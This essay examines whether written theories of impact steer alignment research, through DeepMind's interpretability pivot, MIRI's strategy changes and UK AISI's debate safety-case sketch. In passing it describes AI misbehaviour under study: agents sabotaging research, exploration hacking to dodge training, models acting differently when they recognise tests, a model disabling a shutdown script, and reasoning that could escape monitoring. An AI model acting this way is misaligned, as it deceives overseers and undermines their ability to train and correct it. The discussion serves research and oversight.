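Nanda's list, *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, came out on 11 March 2022, according to a bibliography entry, more than three and a half years before the announcement. Nanda worked at Anthropic then and spent one to three hours on it. A small discussion group scored each theory out of 10 and ranked "force-multiplier on alignment research" first, which means examining a model to find out why it gives misaligned answers. Checking models for deception came second, and helping developers trust one another by inspecting each other's systems came last.

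Nanda warned readers not to take these scores seriously, but the top-scoring theory describes the shutdown investigation well. A theory very close to the team's eventual approach had already been written down in 2022, and a group including Nanda had ranked it first. Nanda's team then spent most of 2024 on SAEs.

In August 2023, Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* went through the list and rejected nearly all of it. One broad objection was that for almost anything people wanted from interpretability, there was probably a better way that didn't use it. Segerie thought that if DeepMind ever announced it had caught a model being deceptive, it would probably have done so with ordinary prompting. Segerie also argued against trying to find dangerous features by listing them all, because a feature that looks like a gun might belong to a dangerous system or to one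 that is good at spotting guns. Segerie concluded that perhaps the main problem was that interpretability reinforced the idea that people must build dangerous AI and then align it. Segerie singled out the interpretability work at DeepMind and OpenAI and asked for "a written plan of what they expect to achieve".

Some of this resembles DeepMind's 2025 position. Segerie expected monitoring a model's written reasoning to be far easier than probing its internals, and the team later called reading that reasoning "remarkably convenient and powerful". But Nanda wasn't persuaded at the time. In a review of the *Longlist* that seems to date from the end of 2023, Nanda largely agreed with Shah's and Richard Ngo's replies to Segerie. Nanda was also unsure how much researchers should think about theories of impact from day to day, and preferred having several in mind to reasoning backwards from "a specific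 and fragile theory of change".

There is a good argument for having several theories of impact, but having several makes the research very hard to argue against. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 19 theories has an independent 10% chance of being right. The chance that at least one is right is 86%. If a critic refutes five of them, it falls only to 77%, and nobody would redirect a team over that. The 86% also doesn't show that interpretability is better than the alternatives, since another field could draw up its own list. A longer list therefore doesn't answer Segerie's point about opportunity cost.

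There are three ways to read this delay. The first is that the writing had no effect, and the experiments and new models would have redirected the team at the same time even if nobody had written a theory of impact for interpretability. The team worked on SAEs for a year after the critique, and the announcement doesn't name Segerie among the people who influenced it. This reading is hard to rule out for the decision to leave reverse-engineering, but it doesn't explain the choice of new projects very well.

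The team's position moved towards the critics' between 2023 and 2025, but more abruptly than we would expect if the writing had persuaded it slowly. At the end of 2023 Nanda sided with Segerie's opponents, and in the first half of 2024 the team was still trying to improve SAEs' scores on standard measures. It changed direction once it began asking what SAEs could do and the answers were poor. The best evidence of slow persuasion is the team's gratitude to Shah for "many long discussions over the years", but those were conversations with a colleague rather than published writing.

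The third possibility, which fits the dates best, is that the arguments only began to matter once there were results to judge them by. Researchers had worried for years that models would behave differently when they recognised a test, but the team says nobody had seen more than minor cases before 2025. In 2022 there wasn't much misaligned behaviour for a "force-multiplier" to explain. Segerie's claim that simpler methods would usually work better was also a forecast in 2023, and by 2025 the team had tried those methods.

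Even so, the dates can't show that the team needed the earlier writing to change its strategy, since the results alone might have been enough. It would help to know whether anyone on the team wrote down in advance what would change their mind, and then changed it when that happened, but no such record is public.

### Does the new procedure crowd out understanding?

If the written procedure does decide which projects survive, it could also do harm. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post by yogesh, argues that pragmatic interpretability judges work by both how much it helps people understand a model and how much it improves a metric, and that the metric comes to dominate. Researchers who work with a model's internals have extra overhead, but they compete with people who just change the prompt. Only projects that beat the simple methods continue, whether or not they taught anybody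 anything. The post's example is a method that uses one language model to describe another's activations in words. Nobody can tell which part of the activations led to a given description, and the describing model may invent thoughts that the other model never had.

The DeepMind team already had a partial answer. A proxy task can itself test understanding when lucky tinkering won't achieve much on it. Examples include finding a goal that someone has hidden in a model and predicting the smallest change to a prompt that will stop the model from deceiving people.

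The objection is harder to answer in the Sonnet case, where measured misalignment rose from 0% to about 8% after the subtraction. The model may have stopped recognising the test and shown its usual behaviour. Or the subtracted pattern may also have contained something related to misalignment, so that removing it made the model behave worse than it ever would in real use. The team mentions this second possibility but doubts that it explains the result. Both explanations fit the 8% rate, so settling the matter would require finding out what the pattern represents, which is the kind of work that yogesh expects to lose out.

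The criticism is still mostly a prediction. It would be more convincing if somebody had tracked a set of projects and counted how many promising attempts at understanding ended because they performed worse than a baseline.

### MIRI's pathway

MIRI works on the theory of how to build AI that people can safely direct. In a fundraising post of December 2017, MIRI (2017) started with a good long-run future and repeatedly asked what would be the likeliest way to get there. The answers form a chain, in which each step depends on the next:

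1. Humanity works out what kind of future it wants and brings it about.
2. To do that well, it needs a stable period without severe time pressure.
3. To get a stable period, it has to end the current period of acute risk.
4. Ending that period takes some new technology.
5. The likeliest source of the technology is AGI that carries out a small set of engineering tasks.
6. For that to be safe, developers must build an aligned AGI with only the abilities it needs.
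7. A project that does this must be careful and well ahead of its rivals, and its developers must understand how their system solves problems.
8. For developers to have that understanding, leading researchers must steer the field early towards designs that people can understand and align.

MIRI directed its research at step 8. It hoped to clear up its own confusion about how reasoning and decision-making work, then share what it learned with the groups most likely to build AGI. It also said that it didn't believe any existing project met its conditions for step 7, though it saw ways one could. The plan therefore assumed that some project would meet them, and MIRI was unusually frank about this. Without such a project, the research could succeed completely and still have nobody suitable to use it.

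MIRI published the pathway after it had already made much of the decision the pathway justified. *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), an earlier MIRI post, reported that senior staff now thought AGI was closer than they had believed. In 2015 MIRI had talked about adding research programmes once it could support a larger team, and by December 2017 it had raised over $3 million that year. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) traced the new work to research that a colleague had begun about three years earlier. MIRI may have had the same pathway in mind all along, since it said that much of its strategic thinking was still unwritten, but the published version can't have started the work.

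Modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numbers a little at a time to improve its answers. Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explained that MIRI thought an AGI built this way would be too opaque to align. Its new research sought an entirely different foundation that was easy to understand from the start, and it hired engineers to build software for testing its ideas. The immediate aim was "deconfusion", or being able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Soares compared this to how mathematicians eventually learned to reason about infinity.

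MIRI's plan would work only if a better foundation existed, its researchers found it before anyone built AGI, and developers then used it. Soares admitted that, for now, the case for progress rested mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. MIRI had ideas about which short-term achievements would count as progress, but it didn't spell them out and kept most of the technical work private, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the plan was on schedule. Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the research to end soon. A year later, MIRI still recommended the 2018 post as a great overview of where it stood.

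### What MIRI gave up in 2020

MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quotes Soares as saying that the project had "largely failed". Soares and Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. Soares didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the problem was too hard, or whether the underlying theory was wrong. Part of the reason for stopping was that progress was too slow given how soon AGI might arrive and how difficult they thought alignment would be.

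The deadline is the clearest link between this explanation and the earlier pathway. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a project has a 5% chance of succeeding in any given year. That gives it a 40% chance of success over ten years and 87% over forty. If the team lowers its estimate to 2% a year after a few slow years, those chances fall to 18% and 55%. A team with forty years could reasonably carry on, but a team with ten should think hard about what else it could do. MIRI thought it might have much less than forty years. Without the deadline, several years of slow progress on a hard theoretical problem would have been a much weaker reason to stop.

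This decision matches its theory better than any in the DeepMind case, but it used very little of that theory. Anyone who expected AGI soon would have felt the same pressure without writing down eight steps. The pathway also didn't specify how fast MIRI needed to move, and it didn't help Soares work out which assumption had failed. Some staff still believed the underlying theory and stayed to try to rescue the research.

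Lack of money probably didn't cause the change. MIRI received about $4.4 million from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2020 and felt secure enough to skip its winter fundraiser. The pandemic may have mattered more. Many researchers spent the year living and working together in fairly rural areas, and MIRI says this led to quicker feedback, more experiments on the questions that divided them, and more changes of direction, including this one, the biggest. The new setting may have made the researchers face a problem they already partly knew about. In 2019 MIRI had reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results.

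As a result of the change, some of those hired for the 2017 research left, and others moved on to different experiments. This was closer to dropping a project than redirecting one, because MIRI didn't yet have a new plan.

### From research to policy

MIRI adopted a new plan in 2023. In a strategy update the following year, its chief executive wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent human extinction. MIRI would now prioritize policy and communications, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, while continuing some technical research.

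This change kept the goal of the 2017 chain and replaced the steps leading to it. MIRI still wanted to end the period of acute risk and give humanity time to think. It had expected a technology built by aligned AGI to make that possible, and now it hoped that governments would. In the update, MIRI says that until recently it had much more hope in a solution that relied on alignment. Readers can compare the update with the 2017 post to see which steps MIRI gave up, which is an advantage of writing a pathway down, whether or not doing so helped MIRI choose.

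MIRI mostly cited events as its reasons for the change. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected, which made a technical solution in time look less likely. The public and policymakers also took the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had thought they would. Yudkowsky's article calling for a halt was the most visited page on *Time* magazine's website for a week, and the heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI still considered its new plan very unlikely to work, but it thought the other plans it knew of were even worse.

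Other groups responded differently to the same events. DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, stayed in technical research and was about to spend a year on SAEs. MIRI had long believed that alignment was extremely hard and that most of the field was avoiding the difficult parts, so more capable models gave it a reason to try to stop AI development. The DeepMind team thought that technical work could still make a real difference, and better models gave it more to study. The groups' theories of impact probably explain much of the difference, but their circumstances must matter too, since a team at Google could hardly make halting AGI development its strategy. People can also follow a theory they have never written down, so the difference is better evidence that researchers' beliefs matter than that writing them down helps.

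Not everyone at MIRI agreed on how to pursue their shared goal. In a footnote to the update, staff member Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the overall decision. Thiergart thought that MIRI's advantage in the medium to long term lay in research, and wanted more technical work that could support regulation, such as safety standards. Thiergart also thought that technical arguments aimed at government advisers and decision-makers at AI companies would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

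The update also describes a much older reversal, which is the clearest example of a plan being abandoned because an assumption it depended on failed. The founders set up MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then looked into the question properly and decided that this was completely wrong, which made the original plan look dangerous. By about 2003 the organisation was working on alignment instead. No experiment or new AI system forced the change, so it must have come mostly from reasoning. But the account is short and was written two decades later, and it doesn't say whether Yudkowsky found the problem by writing the argument out, by discussing it, or in some other way.

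### Changes that nobody publishes

A commenter on the DeepMind announcement, who had been sceptical of this research for years, thanked Nanda for writing it and added, "Most people pivot quietly." Published cases are therefore a poor sample of changes in strategy. Segerie noted in 2023 that two other organisations, Redwood Research and Conjecture, had partly moved away from interpretability, but was unsure of Redwood's reason and introduced it with "I suspect".

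Relying on published changes of strategy could greatly exaggerate the effect of writing a theory of impact. Suppose 100 teams write one and 100 don't, and 30 teams in each group change direction over five years, so the writing makes no difference. Teams that write theories of impact probably also like explaining themselves in public. If half of their changes lead to a post, compared with a tenth of the other group's, an observer will find 15 published changes from teams with a theory and 3 from teams without one. Having a theory will then seem to make a change five times as likely.

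What teams publish also depends on whom they want to reach. DeepMind used its announcement to invite other researchers to join in, while MIRI used its 2018 post to recruit engineers and wrote its 2017 and 2020 posts partly for donors. These readers would rather hear that a team followed the best route to impact than that its members had become bored or fallen out. The reasons in the posts may well be true, but the posts are unlikely to include embarrassing ones.

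The bias can also run the other way. Writing a theory of impact is easiest and most useful before a project begins, when the team hasn't hired anyone or promised anything to a funder. If a team writes out its plan, finds a flaw and never starts the project, it has no change of strategy to announce.

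## Starting a project: research chosen from lists of assumptions

Writing out a plan can also suggest new projects. When a team lists the steps that have no support, finding support for each one is a possible research project. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, set out to build a research programme this way.

A safety case is a structured written argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. Nobody can yet write a convincing one for an AI system that outperforms people and might be trying to deceive them, but researchers can sketch the argument and mark where evidence is missing. UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI* (2024) proposed using these sketches to decide where more research was needed. In May 2025, UK AISI's alignment team published an agenda with a fuller plan. The team would sketch safety cases for promising methods, look for gaps, turn the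 gaps into well-defined problems for existing fields such as theoretical computer science, and fund specialists to solve them.

### The debate sketch

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) works through debate training, in which two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a human judges a small part of the argument, and the systems get rewards based on the judgment. The hope is that honesty will be the best way to win, even when the whole question is too hard for the judge.

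The sketch concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper, after which the company resets the datacentre. The worry is that the agent will sabotage the research, for instance by reporting false results. To show that it won't, the developer has to defend four claims:

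1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as anyone could. This assumes that the agent isn't "exploration hacking", which means avoiding strategies that would earn a high reward so that training doesn't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues didn't know how to rule this out. Their belief that it was the main danger at this step was "mostly a hunch", so they left that evidence box blank.
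2. An agent that plays the game well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases. This assumes that debaters can't win with false arguments whose flaws nobody can find, that human judges make no large systematic errors, and that small errors about individual points don't overturn the conclusion. The last assumption is called stability, and its evidence box is blank too.
3. The error rate stays low once the agent is at work, because the company keeps training it by debate.
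4. At that error rate, the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions the agent takes between resets and how many it needs to do serious harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent takes 5,000 actions between resets and 0.1% of them, about five, are bad. The company can tolerate five if sabotaging a paper takes 50. But if sabotage takes only three, the agent would be dangerous even if the other claims were all true.

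Buhl and colleagues say plainly that their argument isn't strong with current techniques. They wrote it largely to find out what was missing.

### Where the gaps went

Many of the gaps reappeared within three months, either in posts by people who co-wrote the sketch or as questions that UK AISI offered to fund. The dates below come from Irving's list of posts. Irving co-wrote the sketch and was then UK AISI's chief scientist. The funding questions come from the Alignment Project, a fund that UK AISI launched in summer 2025.

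| Gap in the sketch | Earlier work | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| False arguments whose flaws nobody can find | Experiments written up in 2020 | A new debate protocol, 17 June 2025 |
| Stability | Already an assumption of that protocol | Funding question: is this the right definition? |
| Exploration hacking | Notes on countermeasures, March 2025 | Funding question: find a protocol that prevents it |
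| Systematic errors by human judges | A post already in preparation | The post, 14 May 2025, and a funding question |
| Papers that mislead without saying anything false | The team was already developing ideas | A post, 21 May 2025, and funding questions |
| Debaters using one term in two senses | A 2020 protocol that punishes inconsistency | Funding question: can one protocol do both jobs? |

Every gap in the table predates the sketch. Two weeks before the sketch came out, in the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) presented debate protocols and exploration hacking as examples of the team's work. In its agenda, UK AISI didn't present the problems as new, but credited the sketch with making clear exactly what researchers needed to solve and what they could assume while solving it.

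That could still matter a lot. One of the agenda's examples is "eliciting bad contexts", or finding the situations in which a model would misbehave. An interpretability researcher can work on this without decoding a whole network, and a debate theorist can assume someone else will solve it. But the team had already published on this problem in January 2025, four months before the sketch.

Publication dates don't settle the matter, since a team may draft a document for months before releasing it. Buhl and colleagues report that writing the sketch gave them research ideas that became the basis of the alignment section of the institute's agenda, but they don't say which ideas. The most specific testimony comes from a team member, who posted a reply to a reader within days of the agenda's release saying that the exercise had made exploration hacking look like a larger share of the problem than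 the team member had thought. This is a change of priority, and it concerns a gap that the team had no ready answer to.

### From a hidden flaw to a corrected theorem

The assumption about hidden flaws has the best-documented history. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Some debaters won with long, complicated arguments that were false, though neither side could find the mistake. An honest opponent could only say that something seemed wrong. Barnes called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

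*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the mistake. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If the prover has hidden a flaw that neither side can find, the estimator can assign low probabilities, and the prover can't reliably show that any of them is wrong.

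An estimator can attack a correct argument in the same way, by casting a little doubt on many subclaims at once. Stability prevents this. An argument is ρ-stable if the chance of reaching the wrong conclusion is at most ρ × ε whenever every subclaim's estimated probability is within ε of the truth.

Suppose an argument has 20 subclaims, all true, and the estimator gives each a 1% chance of being false. If the conclusion needs all 20, the estimator can assume that they fail one at a time, which gives the conclusion a 20% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 20. If the conclusion fails only when at least ten subclaims fail together, the estimator can give it at most a 2% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 2. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, five rounds would take 3.2 million debates for the fragile argument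 and 32 for the robust one.

This work was well under way before the sketch. Buhl and colleagues call the protocol "forthcoming" and take the stability assumption from it, so in this case the research project shaped the list. The protocol paper followed 40 days later. Irving co-wrote both papers and the original 2018 debate proposal, and had discussed the problem with Brown-Cohen in a 2024 post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*.

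The next development looks more like a list leading to a result. In August 2025 the Alignment Project asked whether the paper's version of stability was "the right notion". It was not, because the original definition used conditional probabilities (the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to others), which made the main theorem wrong. Three complexity theorists, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found the error and repaired the proof with a definition that uses the probability of each subclaim by itself. They became co-authors of the version dated July 2026.

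The funding question may have drawn them in, but there is little evidence that it did. It was about a different complaint, that the definition made the protocol resource-intensive to run. The paper's acknowledgements mention other grants for Li and Xun but none from the Alignment Project. Complexity theorists also find errors in published theorems without anyone asking them to. An account from the three of how they came to the paper would be better evidence than any comparison of dates.

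The corrected theorem fills only part of the gap. The bound on the estimator's extra work includes a factor of 2 to the power of 3q, where q is the number of subclaims in a round. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. The proof also shows that a good estimator exists but doesn't give a practical way to train one, so the sketch's first claim is still unsupported. In an interview Tom Reed recorded for 80,000 Hours on 29 June 2026, a year after the protocol came out, Irving said of obfuscated arguments, "We don't have a good solution to this problem."

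### Gaps outside the authors' own field

Debate theorists would probably have found gaps in debate theory and worked on them even without a safety case. A gap that needs somebody else's expertise is better evidence, because the authors are less likely to have listed it out of habit.

Exploration hacking is one of these. Buhl and colleagues suggested singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn, as one of several possible remedies. The research group Timaeus had pioneered its use in alignment. In 2026 Irving, Pfau and others from UK AISI joined people from Timaeus to found Resolution, a nonprofit that works on both. Its founders write that debate is useless if the safe outcomes exist in theory but practical training can't reach them, which is the worry behind the sketch's first claim. They say their earlier work together was one of the main reasons they joined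 forces.

So the sketch may have helped to start an organization, Resolution. But the sketch cited Timaeus's research, so the two groups knew of each other's work before it came out. Resolution's founders also wanted a larger organization for donors to fund, shared security, and enough money to automate much of their research.

A published list might affect outsiders more than the people who wrote it. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Edmund Lau's write-up of Irving's October 2025 talk, argues that well-posed problems motivate scientists, so alignment researchers should write theirs down in the language of other fields. An economist who has never thought about alignment has no existing alignment project to justify, so if they start one after reading a list, the list was probably part of the reason.

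UK AISI published its list together with an offer of up to £1 million, so the list's effect is hard to separate from the money's. According to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026), the institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. It also welcomed proposals on problems that weren't on the list, so we can't credit the list with all 60 projects.

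Some of the funded projects clearly build on earlier work. One of the three that UK AISI describes in detail is LawZero's "Scientist AI", which the funding questions cite as existing work. Another will test whether a method of training networks that grantee Eva Silverstein had already developed with a colleague can steer training towards aligned systems, which sounds like a redirected project. Others don't obviously match any gap in the debate sketch. For example, Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes a planned mathematical model of how training can produce a catastrophically misaligned system.

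Some areas on the list had far more detailed questions than others. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* attributes much of this to what the institute and its collaborators had worked on so far, and gives the many questions about debate as an example. But the introduction to the Alignment Project's agenda says that its areas were deliberately chosen from those the AI safety community underrates. Both explanations can be true, since people who specialise in a neglected subject usually think that others underrate it.

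Choosing a method first also limits what a list of assumptions can contain. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment researchers for borrowing the safety case from industries such as aviation without enough of the practice around it. Engineers in those industries use the case throughout a system's life to work out how to reduce hazards. Part of this criticism does not apply to the debate sketch, because its authors wrote it long before anyone could build the system and used it to plan research. But they started by asking what debate needed. That question can lead to many good questions about debate, but it is unlikely to lead researchers to conclude that they should work on something else.

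### DeepMind's research areas

When Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced its change of strategy, it published a list of research areas, some of which it chose by working backwards from a theory of change. For example, if a model does something harmful, its developers need to know whether it was scheming or confused, because the two call for very different responses. This need leads to "model biology", the study of what drives a model's behaviour. If developers want to use a model they don't trust, they need ways to monitor it that take little compute, which leads to research on better probes.

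The reasoning is sensible, but the team had already done or supervised much of the work it uses as illustration. Its example of telling scheming from confusion is its own investigation of a model that disabled a shutdown script. The area on models that reason at length features three papers that team members had supervised. The team also explains that it selected theories of change that don't require high-confidence explanations, because interpretability is good at qualitative insights and weak at complete or precise ones. Choosing theories partly to suit its methods is a reasonable way for the team to find work it is good at, but it means the theories can't fully explain why the team does interpretability.

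One item on the list is that future models may reason in long lists of numbers instead of words, which would stop people from monitoring them by reading their reasoning. The team considers it a high priority to find out whether interpretability could replace this monitoring, but thinks much useful work is difficult now because nobody knows which of today's experimental models resemble the ones that will matter. Given that difficulty, if somebody starts a serious project on this because of the list, that will be better evidence of the list's influence than another study of shutdown behaviour. A citation alone wouldn't be enough, since researchers can easily cite a well-known team's priorities to justify a topic they chose for other reasons.

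### Research plans for new researchers

New researchers might offer a cleaner test because they have fewer old projects to defend. MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring alignment researchers with experienced mentors, has had its fellows write research plans that include a theory of change and a threat model, which is an account of how AI could cause serious harm.

Applicants choose mentors largely for their research topics, so they have made much of their choice of project before they write a plan. Grading the plans wouldn't show whether writing them changed that choice, because a fellow could argue well for a project without reconsidering it. A better test would compare the share of fellows who changed project after writing a plan with the share who did so in a similar group that began work without one. The comparison needs the second group because beginners often change project in the first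 few weeks anyway, when an experiment fails or a mentor has a better idea.

The Alignment Project had a similar stage, in which UK AISI staff helped shortlisted applicants refine their theories of change, work plans and budgets. In its announcement, the institute reported how many applicants passed each round, but not how many changed their research question.

### Which came first, the list or the project?

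For the debate work, the evidence favours existing interests. The researchers, the problem and most of the protocol were there before the sketch, and the sketch put them in order and perhaps moved exploration hacking up the list. For outsiders the question is more open. A dated record could help to answer it, if somebody started keeping it before the list existed. It would need to contain:

- what each author was working on and planned to do next
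- successive drafts of the list, showing who added each gap and when
- for each later project, when its researchers had the idea, whether they had read the list by then, and what they would otherwise have done
- the gaps that nobody took up.

If lists of assumptions lead to new projects, work should appear on important gaps that none of the authors had worked on. Those gaps will tend to stay empty, while the familiar ones fill up, if authors mostly list what they already like. Counting only the gaps that led to papers would hide the difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a list has ten gaps and its authors go on to publish on five of them. The list looks productive, but if they had already begun four of those projects, it can have led to at most one.

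A funder could run an experiment that would give better evidence than any record. UK AISI said it wanted to make the thinner parts of its list as detailed as the rest. It could have published the detailed questions for one field at a time, in random order, while offering the same money in every field throughout. If newcomers then arrived sooner in the fields whose questions came out first, the written questions would be the likely reason. The institute has since said on its *The Alignment Project* page that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, but it expects to offer other academic grants, which could use the same design.

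## What researchers say about choosing work by its impact

Until a funder runs an experiment like that, the most direct evidence about alignment researchers' choices is what they say about them. Some say that asking about impact led them to leave a project. Others see little point in writing down what good researchers already think about, and a few believe choosing work by its impact does harm. Most talk about reasoning in general, and only some mention writing anything down.

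### Regrets and changes of direction

Alex Turner worked on theorems about power-seeking, the tendency of AI systems to gather resources because resources help with almost any goal. Turner later regretted not stopping sooner. When a fellow researcher asked why, Turner imagined someone writing, after alignment had been solved, that it "might not have been solved except for" this work. Turner didn't think that sounded realistic.

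This one-sentence theory of impact sets a very high standard. Most pathways only show that research could help, whereas Turner asked whether success would have depended on it. Nearly all research fails that test, including plenty that is worth doing. The fellow researcher applied the same test and got the opposite answer, because other people might build on the theorems to design systems with no incentive to seek power. Turner's test also left out the formal paper's usefulness for convincing machine-learning researchers that alignment is hard.

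Turner's theorems described optimal policies, meaning the best possible behaviour for a given goal. A critic warned that thinking about optimal policies was misguided, because the optimal human would probably be born knowing a vast amount, and we can learn nothing from that about how people behave. Turner disagreed at the time, but in a note added later called this "a serious error" that had made the work "way less impactful".

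The critic had identified what was arguably the assumption the project most depended on. Turner read the objection and answered it in writing, but the project didn't change then. Turner reports thinking about the exchange several times afterwards, so the criticism may have had a delayed effect. It's also possible that Turner came to the same view independently and then remembered who had said it first.

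Nanda says DeepMind's work on SAEs became far more productive once the team started asking "what can we do with this technique?" That question is about impact, but researchers can ask it without writing down a theory of impact.

Tan gives more detail about what came before a change of direction. Tan committed fully to SAEs after hearing about "sparse feature circuits", which were meant to explain a language model's behaviour from end to end by tracing how its features affect one another. Tan built a tool for displaying these circuits at a hackathon, then tried to extend the method during a training programme run by Nanda. The results were mediocre, and a search for the circuits that make a small Google model refuse requests found little of interest.

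In arguing for leaving, Tan compares mechanistic interpretability to curing diseases by understanding every gene in the human genome. This has worked for some diseases, but people practised inoculation long before anyone had a germ theory. This is an argument about impact pathways, because it implies that a useful treatment doesn't require a complete understanding first. But Tan also gives personal reasons for making little progress in six months, including poor self-management, a lack of mentors and "mediocre research taste", and thinks "the biggest issue is motivation". If that is right, Tan might have left even with a convincing theory of impact for staying.

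### Should research organisations draw diagrams?

In 2020 a researcher asked on the Effective Altruism Forum, which serves a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, whether research organisations should make theory of change diagrams. These flowcharts connect an organisation's activities to the outcomes it wants. The researcher knew of two research organisations with a public diagram, and the count later rose to six, including MIRI with its 2017 pathway. Most of the people who replied worked outside alignment, but they shared alignment researchers' difficulty in judging research whose benefits might come many years later.

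The best evidence of a change in what people chose to work on came from the Happier Lives Institute, which studies wellbeing. One staff member described making the diagram as "quite a painful process" of spelling out assumptions and talking them through, but thought that without it the plan would have been less thoughtful and colleagues would have had different plans in mind. The institute then asked people it hoped to influence what worried them about measures of subjective wellbeing and what new information would make them more likely to use these measures. It based its research agenda on their answers.

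That is a believable way for a written theory to start new research. The institute wrote down who had to act differently, realised that it didn't know what would persuade them, and asked them. It could have surveyed its audience without a diagram, and the account comes from staff describing their own organisation in public, but outsiders can check the survey and the agenda.

The researcher who started the discussion had helped make a diagram at another organisation, Convergence Analysis, and found that it helped the group choose ways to measure its progress. The diagram left out the arrows between activities and outcomes, partly because there were so many that they would have cluttered the page. This makes it much less useful for choosing projects, because readers can't see which outcomes depend on which activities, or which single failure would make a project pointless.

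One respondent strongly favoured explicit planning, mostly because it improves leaders' thinking. The respondent had seen a programme try to evaluate its impact after some years with no record of how participants were doing at the start, so staff had to rely on memory. The managers of another programme realised after some months that they had designed it for people like themselves. In the respondent's view, a good planning process is a "glorified checklist" that makes leaders look at things they would otherwise miss.

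But the respondent had found that people running research organisations often disagreed, sometimes so strongly that the disagreement determined which job the respondent took. The leaders felt they had already thought about strategy "organically" and that a formal exercise wouldn't add enough to justify the time. The respondent moved some way towards their view because many of them had at least as much experience running organisations as the respondent did.

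It's hard to know how much weight to give the leaders' confidence, because people don't notice the assumptions they overlook. Leaders would probably feel they had planned well enough whether or not they had. On the other hand, the respondent's examples are about programmes with participants, where the standard mistakes are well known. A checklist is less likely to include an assumption that would ruin a new line of research.

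A sceptic from a small research organisation made a similar case to the leaders', arguing that the organisation should hire researchers for their ability to set priorities and that they should think about paths to impact in every decision. The sceptic's reaction to being asked to write a theory of change was, "Who is this for?" The sceptic preferred a leaner process, in which one person writes up what could be improved and the core staff discuss the few questions that seem most important and least obvious.

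Yet the same sceptic once wrote something very like a theory of impact. It listed things the organisation might try to build up, such as money, influence and contacts with similar groups, and scored how useful each would be depending on which interventions turned out to matter most. The document led to few important changes right away, but in 2017 the organisation made major changes that "strongly reflected" its conclusions. Either the document influenced the organisation late, or the sceptic had noticed early what colleagues later saw. The sceptic kept it private because it was unpolished and because some of the items might have made outsiders think the organisation saw people as instruments. Anyone judging the effect of such writing only from published documents would have missed this case.

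Another respondent had just finished a project with one of America's ten largest foundations, where management wanted everything put into diagrams. Some reports contained page after page of tiny boxes. The respondent worried that staff were spending huge amounts of time on diagrams that few people would read, but still favoured small ones, with perhaps twenty boxes at most. The researcher who had asked the original question suggested that a diagram's value might depend partly on whether the people making it believe in the exercise.

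If the tools help only people who believe in them, praise from volunteers is a poor guide to what would happen if everyone had to use them. The Happier Lives Institute voluntarily went through a painful process and produced a research agenda, but a team that did the same exercise because a funder asked might get nothing from it.

### The case for curiosity

The strongest criticism of choosing work by its impact came in response to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the 2025 post in which DeepMind's interpretability team explained its change of strategy. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, was sceptical of its focus on theories of change, comparative advantage and work that pays off within ten years. Ngo's argument, including a premise that emerged only later in the discussion, runs roughly as follows:

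1. Important scientific contributions often come from open-ended curiosity and a drive to uncover deep truths.
2. For the most important breakthroughs, it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change in advance. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all before they had the theories.
3. People who choose projects by their theory of change will therefore tend to pass over the work that leads to breakthroughs.
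4. Alignment needs work of this kind, because efforts that don't aim at a principled understanding can't be relied on to help.

So a field that chooses projects by their impact pathways will tend to miss the work it most needs. Ngo called the second premise a "provocative version" of the claim.

Rohin Shah, a DeepMind safety researcher, mainly disputed the fourth premise. He thinks the "vast, vast majority of progress in the world" is incremental, and that methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe. Ngo replied that such work might reduce the risk, but only if people got lucky, and that it could easily do harm. Shah accepted that any large group of safety researchers might make things worse, but thought they substantially reduce the risk on average.

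Both could be right about how science usually advances. Suppose 100 incremental projects are worth 10 each, while 99 of 100 curiosity-driven projects produce nothing and the other is worth 2,000. Incremental work accounts for 100 of the 101 successes, as Shah would expect, but the one breakthrough is worth twice as much as all the incremental projects together. If the breakthrough were worth 500, it would be worth only half as much as they are. These numbers are made up, and nobody knows the real ones for alignment. But counting successes can't settle the argument, because the answer depends heavily on how much the rarest ones are worth.

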